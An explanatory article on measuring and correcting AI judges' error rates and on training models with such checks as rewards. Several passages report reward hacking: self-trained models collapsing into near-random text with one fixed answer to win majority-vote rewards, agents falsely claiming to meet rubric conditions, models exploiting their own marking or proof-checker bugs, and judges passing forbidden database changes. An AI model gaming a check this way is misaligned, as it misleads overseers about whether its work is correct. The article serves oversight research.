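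The two papers also disagree about whether a long chain of reasoning before the verdict reduces the harmful bias. The first found that it did, while the second found limited evidence for this in a controlled test.

A checker's accuracy on questions with known answers is more likely to carry over to open questions if the check doesn't involve solving the problem. The GRIM test uses the same arithmetic for a routine survey as for a surprising discovery, so the difficulty of the research question doesn't affect it. To test judges, the overseer can record their verdicts on open questions now and score those verdicts as people settle the answers, although people may settle the easier questions first.

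### A small sample labelled by experts

The most direct test is to draw a random sample of the outputs under review, have experts decide which are right, and compare their decisions with the checker's. The experts have to try to judge every output in the sample, because skipping the hard ones will make the checker look better than it is.

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated airline and retail tasks in which agents could change a customer database. A judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked again, but agreed with the benchmark's known answers only 56.2% of the time. In 11 cases an agent made a forbidden change. The judge passed at least 10 of these, and a stronger judge passed 6. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether a change was expected with whether one had occurred. On 120 cases that two people had labelled independently,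 no judge did significantly better than this rule.

An evaluator can use measured error rates to correct a pass rate. Let *p* be the true share of correct outputs, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate. The check passes *p*(1 − *r*) correct outputs and (1 − *p*)*a* wrong ones, so

reported pass rate = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (reported pass rate − *a*) / (1 − *r* − *a*).

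Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Claude Opus 5.5, given no extra material, judged 23.0% of the solar-cell answers correct. Its false acceptance rate was 11.1% and its false rejection rate was 30.7%. The corrected figure is (0.230 − 0.111) / (1 − 0.307 − 0.111), or 20.4%, which matches the true share so closely because the error rates come from the same answers.

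Correcting a judge's score with error rates measured on other answers can give a badly wrong result. Opus 5.5 marked 66.4% of the SQL system's answers correct. Correcting that figure with the average error rates for all six systems would give 95%, but the true share was 52.6%. The judge accepted far more of this system's wrong answers than the average rate implies.

The correction also magnifies chance errors when a judge is weak. Without extra material, Qwen3-14B's two error rates add up to 86.8%, so the correction divides by 0.132. An error of one percentage point in the judge's reported pass rate therefore becomes an error of about 7.6 points in the corrected result.

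*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, avoids borrowed error rates by combining a judge's verdicts on a large batch with expert labels for a random part of it. With a pass counted as 1 and a failure as 0, the estimate is

judge's pass rate on the whole batch + average of (expert's verdict − judge's verdict) in the sample.

Suppose a judge passes 62% of 10,000 outputs and experts label 200 of them. Among those 200, the judge passes 30 that the experts reject and fails 6 that they accept. Its pass rate on the labeled outputs is therefore too high by (30 − 6)/200, or 12 percentage points, and subtracting this from 62% gives an estimate that 50% of all outputs are correct. The 95% margin of error is about 5.7 points, compared with 6.9 points if the evaluator used only the 200 labels. Reaching 5.7 points without the judge would take about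 290 labels.

The number of labels saved depends on the judge's accuracy. With Opus 5.5's unaided verdicts on the solar-cell answers, this basic method would need only about 7% fewer labels. A later version, which gives inaccurate verdicts less weight, would need about 31% fewer. With Qwen3-14B, the basic method would do worse than ignoring the judge.

Both methods require experts who can find the right answers. If nobody can yet determine whether the outputs are correct, as with claim (f), there are no labels to collect.

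### How many cases are enough?

A check that makes no mistakes in a test may still have a substantial error rate. If it fails in a share *f* of cases, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives approximately

*f* = 3 / *n*.

After 300 cases without a failure, an overseer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. With one failure in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

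A test case counts only if the check could have made the relevant mistake on it. To show that a judge accepts fewer than 1% of wrong outputs, the overseer needs 300 wrong outputs, and the judge has to catch them all. If one output in five is wrong, experts have to label about 1,500 outputs to find 300 wrong ones.

Published tests are often much smaller. One method in *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) caught all 11 flaws in a test document. The paper gives a 95% interval of 74% to 100% for the method's recall and applies that interval only to the test set. The same method caught 29 of 33 variants of the flaws.

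Those variants all came from one document, so they aren't 33 independent cases. Suppose an overseer plants ten errors in each of 30 papers, and the checker's successes within a paper have a correlation of 0.3. The 300 errors then count as about 81 independent ones by the formula for effective votes. If the checker catches all of them, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3.7% instead of 1%.

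*Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Ni, 2026) measured the effect of such clusters when many agents attempt the same tasks. When the calculation assumed independent cases, a judge could qualify for 98% of the evaluations, yet its error rate exceeded the agreed limit in 17.5% of resampled sets of tasks. With a method that allowed for the clusters, a small judge trained for the purpose could take over 30% to 59% of the evaluations at an error limit of 10%.

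### How long do the results stay valid?

Error rates go out of date as models change. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained. By this measure, 44% had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% persisted and 6% had become stronger.

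Three of the ten findings about models as judges, reviewers and raters persisted or became stronger. Judges' preference for their own answers grew, while their preference for longer answers weakened. An earlier preference for AI-written abstracts disappeared, and the trend reversed. A finding can stop holding overall across the 20 models while the effect remains strong in some of them, so an overseer can't assume that a particular new judge has lost an old bias.

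*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) points out that some results last longer than others. A single new release can change a ranking of models, but a finding about how far students trust AI may hold for years. A judge's error rate is more like the ranking, since it can change with the model, but the formula for correcting a pass rate doesn't depend on the model.

Sometimes nobody can repeat the original measurement because the model is no longer available. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models named in the study were unavailable by August 2026. A judge can also change while keeping the same name. Litvak notes that providers update some models in place, and lists the date of every run for this reason.

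An overseer should therefore keep a set of test cases and rerun it whenever the judge changes. The set should stay private, because a later model may learn the answers from a published one. Litvak published the planted errors anyway, reasoning that anyone could make a new set from ten other papers.

A new answering model also requires new measurements, even with the same judge, because its mistakes may be harder to spot. If developers use a check to train a model, the model's outputs change during training, so *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recommends measuring the check's errors on those outputs throughout.

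## What happens when models are trained on these checks?

An overseer can use a check as a filter, which discards outputs that fail and leaves the model unchanged. A developer can also use the check as a reward in reinforcement learning, where it scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The model then produces more outputs that pass, including wrong ones that the check fails to catch.

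Suppose that 40% of a model's outputs are correct, 58% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 2% are wrong in a way that always passes the check. The check passes 90% of the correct outputs and 5% of the ordinary errors. It works well as a filter, since 88% of the outputs it passes are correct. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of output by its pass rate, then rescales the frequencies to add up to 100%.

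| Rounds of training | Outputs that pass the check | Outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 40% |
| 2 | 90% | 94% |
| 30 | 95% | 46% |
| 50 | 99% | 9% |

The first two rounds remove nearly all the ordinary errors. After that, the errors that always pass the check slowly displace the correct outputs, which fail it one time in ten. A developer who watched only the pass rate would think the model was still improving. Real training can also introduce errors the model never made before.

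### Agreement with the majority answer

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used majority votes as a reward. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the test questions without the answers. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Each response used for training gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

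On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its accuracy rose from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500 but fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%, on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. Llama-3.1-8B gained less, going from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME.

The method can work even when most of the labels are wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and ten samples contain 12 once, 15 twice and seven other wrong answers once each. Because 15 wins the vote, both 15s are wrongly rewarded and the 12 is not rewarded. The other seven answers correctly get no reward, so seven of the ten rewards are right. On AIME, only 37% of Qwen's initial labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. The rewards become less accurate as more samples agree on the same wrong answer. If all ten samples give 15, all ten rewards are wrong.

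In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model in a similar way on larger sets of problems. On two of the three sets, it did about as well on separate test problems as a model trained with the correct answers. On the third and hardest set, DAPO, it improved for 400 to 600 steps and reached 75% of the final performance of a model trained with answers, but then its performance collapsed. The model had learned to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. Because all its samples gave the same answer, it received nearly the maximum reward.

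He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the mathematics. If *p* is the probability of the majority answer, training fully against this reward changes it to

*p*′ = *p*e^(1/β) / [*p*e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*],

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its previous state. The odds of the majority answer therefore grow by the same factor each time. Suppose a wrong answer starts at 40%, the correct one at 30%, and the factor is 2. After five rounds the wrong answer has a probability of about 96% and the correct one about 2%. The researchers prove that the probability converges to 1 if the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely. Real updates are smaller, so convergence takes longer.

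They also trained Qwen3-1.7B with four rewards based on the model's own confidence. These failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole text led to very short answers, because each added word lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy led to repetition. Nearly all the settings eventually reduced accuracy, and even the most stable ones did so after about 1,000 steps.

Developers can delay or avoid the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues found a good point to stop training using correct answers to 1% of the problems. Their training stayed stable when they took all the labels from the original model, or used only the easiest third of the problems. Training on 128 problems or fewer did not collapse in experiments by He and colleagues. *Co-rewarding* (2025) makes training more stable by taking the reward from another version of the question or from a source other than the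 current model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a check with software tools, which can overturn a popular wrong answer. Of these remedies, only correct answers and outside tools add new evidence about what is true.

### Coherence among a model's own labels

Instead of asking which answer is most common, a developer can look for the set of answers that fit together best. In 2022, Burns and colleagues did this with a probe of the model's internal state. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), gives the model a question followed by "Yes" and then the same question followed by "No". If *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probe's probabilities that each version is true, CCS minimises

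[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that avoids the first penalty by assigning 50% to everything.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, searched for coherent labels instead. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), gives a set of true-or-false labels the score

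α Σᵢ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all other labels) − number of contradictions,

where *y*ᵢ is the label of example *x*ᵢ and α sets the weight of the first term. That term is high when the model can predict each label from the others. It would also be high if every label were "true", so the second term penalises contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same sum correct. The search starts with about eight random labels, adds or revises one at a time, and repairs contradictions as it goes. The developers then train the model on the result.

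| Task | Provided labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

*Test accuracy for Llama models. The provided labels were correct answers in the first two rows and one person's judgements in the third.*

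Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored as well as an assistant trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. Another model assigned the scores, so they don't measure truth directly.

The result for common misconceptions is weaker than it looks. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* that the consistency rule for this task used the correct answers to decide which labels had to match, so a model that recognised one false answer could use the rule to infer that others were false too. They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On the third task, its label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, even with the original settings.

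### The most coherent view need not be true

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that CCS can't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property. Let *h* be 1 for questions that have a given property, such as containing the letter q, and 0 for the rest. A probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* gets a perfect score, because both terms of the formula are zero.

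The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. To test whether it does, the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many of the resulting probes detected which word was present but were no better than chance at detecting whether the review was positive. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned to predict that opinion.

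ICM has a similar weakness. In a deliberately impossible test, Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, without telling the model, and ICM did no better than guessing. A false belief widespread in the training data may be easier for the model to pick up than the truth, which would be more worrying.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods, including CCS, for this kind of failure. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead. They were also about as confident on political value judgements, which have no correct answer, as on mathematics. The researchers didn't test methods that retrain the whole model, so the results may not apply fully to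 ICM.

### Rubric scores

A rubric reward pays for each condition that an output meets. If *m*ᵢ is 1 when the judge considers condition *i* met and 0 otherwise, and *w*ᵢ is its weight, the reward is

Σ *w*ᵢ*m*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ.

Developers can train models on these checks when a task has no single correct answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) reports that this produced better results on medical questions than training on a single overall rating.

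A rubric defines what an output needs more clearly than an overall rating does, but an agent may find it easier to appear to meet a condition than to meet it. Suppose the rubric for the tutoring paper gives one point for using five random seeds. A judge that reads only the paper will award the point if the agent writes that it used five seeds. Training can then reinforce making this claim whether or not it is true.

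Developers often build rubrics from a reference answer, so rubric rewards can still depend on a reference. A condition such as "mentions that the drug is unsafe in pregnancy" already contains part of that answer.

### Trained proof checkers

A model can also earn its reward from a check that is easier than the task. He et al. gave small Qwen3 models a puzzle that involved combining numbers to reach a target, then had them mark their own solutions. The rewards became less accurate around training step 200, as the model began to exploit its own marking, but then recovered. The models kept getting better at the puzzle, and one already trained to follow instructions rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

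Proofs are much harder to check than sums. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek used grades from experts to train a model to grade proofs and list their faults. This checker could give the right grade while inventing the faults, so they trained a second model to confirm that the faults were real. They then trained a model to write proofs, rewarding it for high grades from the checker and for judging its own work honestly. The proof-writing model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

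The proof writer doesn't need a reference solution for each new problem, but the checker got its standards from experts. The checker also has to improve along with the writer. In Sun's test, several ordinary checkers accepted a proof that used a familiar rule where it didn't apply. If a trained checker made the same mistake, it would reward the writer for such proofs and encourage more of them.

A formal proof checker avoids this problem. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trained on millions of problems that a program had translated into Lean. He and colleagues argue that such a checker does not become less reliable as the model improves. That is true of how it checks logic, but a model could still earn rewards by proving a badly translated statement or exploiting a bug like the one that let the false Collatz disproof through.

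### Training with and without references

In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reference helps during training. DeepSeek-V3 wrote reference responses to 60,000 instructions for about $40. Two smaller models first learned to imitate these responses. Each model then wrote five responses to every instruction and compared them in pairs, either with or without the reference. The researchers then trained each model to prefer its best response to its worst.

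| Model | Benchmark | After imitation only | Judging without references | Judging with references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval | 53.9 | 67.5 | 73.1 |
| | Arena-Hard | 42.2 | 53.8 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-SFT | AlpacaEval | 48.8 | 65.1 | 70.0 |
| | Arena-Hard | 56.5 | 71.8 | 74.1 |

Judging with references raised scores by 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 on Arena-Hard compared with judging without them, averaged over the two models, though the uncertainty ranges overlap on Arena-Hard for both. Judging without references had already raised scores by 11.6 to 16.3 points over imitation alone, so most of the improvement in this second stage didn't need them. But both versions had first learned from the references, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would do if it never saw any.

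The references helped most with coding and mathematics. On both benchmarks, a judge model compares each response with one from GPT-4, so the scores measure the judge's preferences, and a response can score well despite false claims that sound convincing.

### Does training draw out knowledge or entrench errors?

An optimistic reading of these results is that the models already know more than their ordinary answers show, and training gets them to use that knowledge. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) supports this reading with a theoretical argument that a model trained on a vast amount of text is the best available guide to which answers plausibly belong together. Choosing coherent answers would therefore help it avoid learning accidental patterns from a few examples. A more pessimistic reading is that training makes the model more certain of whatever it already believes,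 true or false.

The two readings predict different results on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong. An experimenter can use an answer key to find these questions, train the model on them without using the key, and then test it on both the training questions and new ones. If training only reinforces errors, the model should stay wrong on the training questions and do no better on the new ones.

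He and colleagues ran this experiment with 32 problems on which Qwen3-1.7B's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 training steps, none of the majority answers was correct, yet the model improved on two other sets of competition problems. In a related test, they trained it separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding confidence. In 22 cases, the model kept its first answer and its confidence rose. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

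Both readings are therefore partly correct. Training entrenched errors on the problems the model practised, but also taught it something useful for other problems. That may have been a general skill or just better habits, such as finishing within the length limit. In the TTRL experiments, a smaller Qwen model's responses became up to 73% shorter, which would help on a test that cuts off long answers.

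*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* also supports the optimistic reading. Training a model to deceive lowered its accuracy. Rewarding it with peer-prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy without using any correct answers, presumably because the model still had the knowledge.

A second experiment can test whether such training teaches a model anything new. If it only draws out what the model already knows, adding more examples should soon stop helping, while adding more examples with correct labels should keep helping. Shrivastava and colleagues compared training sets of about 2,000 and 30,000 examples. On the small sets, simple methods that used no correct labels achieved 91% to 99% of the improvement that came from training on correct labels. On the large sets, correct labels added about 10 percentage points of accuracy, while the other methods mostly gained nothing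 or fell to near-chance accuracy. The researchers didn't run ICM on the large sets.

These experiments used fairly small models and questions with known answers. A stronger model may have more knowledge to draw out, but on a new question nobody can tell beforehand whether its most common answer is wrong. Training on agreement also makes later agreement less informative, because the model has learned to give consistent answers. An overseer therefore needs to judge its answers with a check that wasn't used in training.
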